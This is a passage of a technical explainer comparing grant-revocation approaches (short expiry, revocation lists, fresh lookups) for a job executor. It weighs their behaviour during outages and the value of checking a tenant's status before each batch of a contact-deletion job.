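| Short expiry | Up to 10 minutes | Existing grants work until they expire, but agents can't get new ones |
| Revocation list | About 1 minute | The executor uses its last copy, which gradually becomes outdated |
| Fresh lookup | Usually less than a second | The executor must refuse the job or run it without checking |

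Refusing every job during an outage of the lookup service could stop work for all customers, but running jobs without the check would give an attacker with a revoked grant a reason to disrupt the service. A sensible compromise is to refuse deletions and payments but allow low-risk reads if the executor confirmed the tenant's status within the last few minutes. An executor that uses a revocation list needs a similar limit on the list's age, or it could keep accepting suspended tenants throughout a long outage.

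The executor can verify short-lived grants offline, but if the issuer is down for more than ten minutes, every existing grant expires and work stops. Longer grants would keep jobs running, but they would also give a suspended tenant more time to act.

None of these checks stops a job that has already started. If Acme's worker deletes the 6,100 contacts in batches of 500 and checks the tenant's status before each batch, a suspension halfway through would save most of the remaining contacts.
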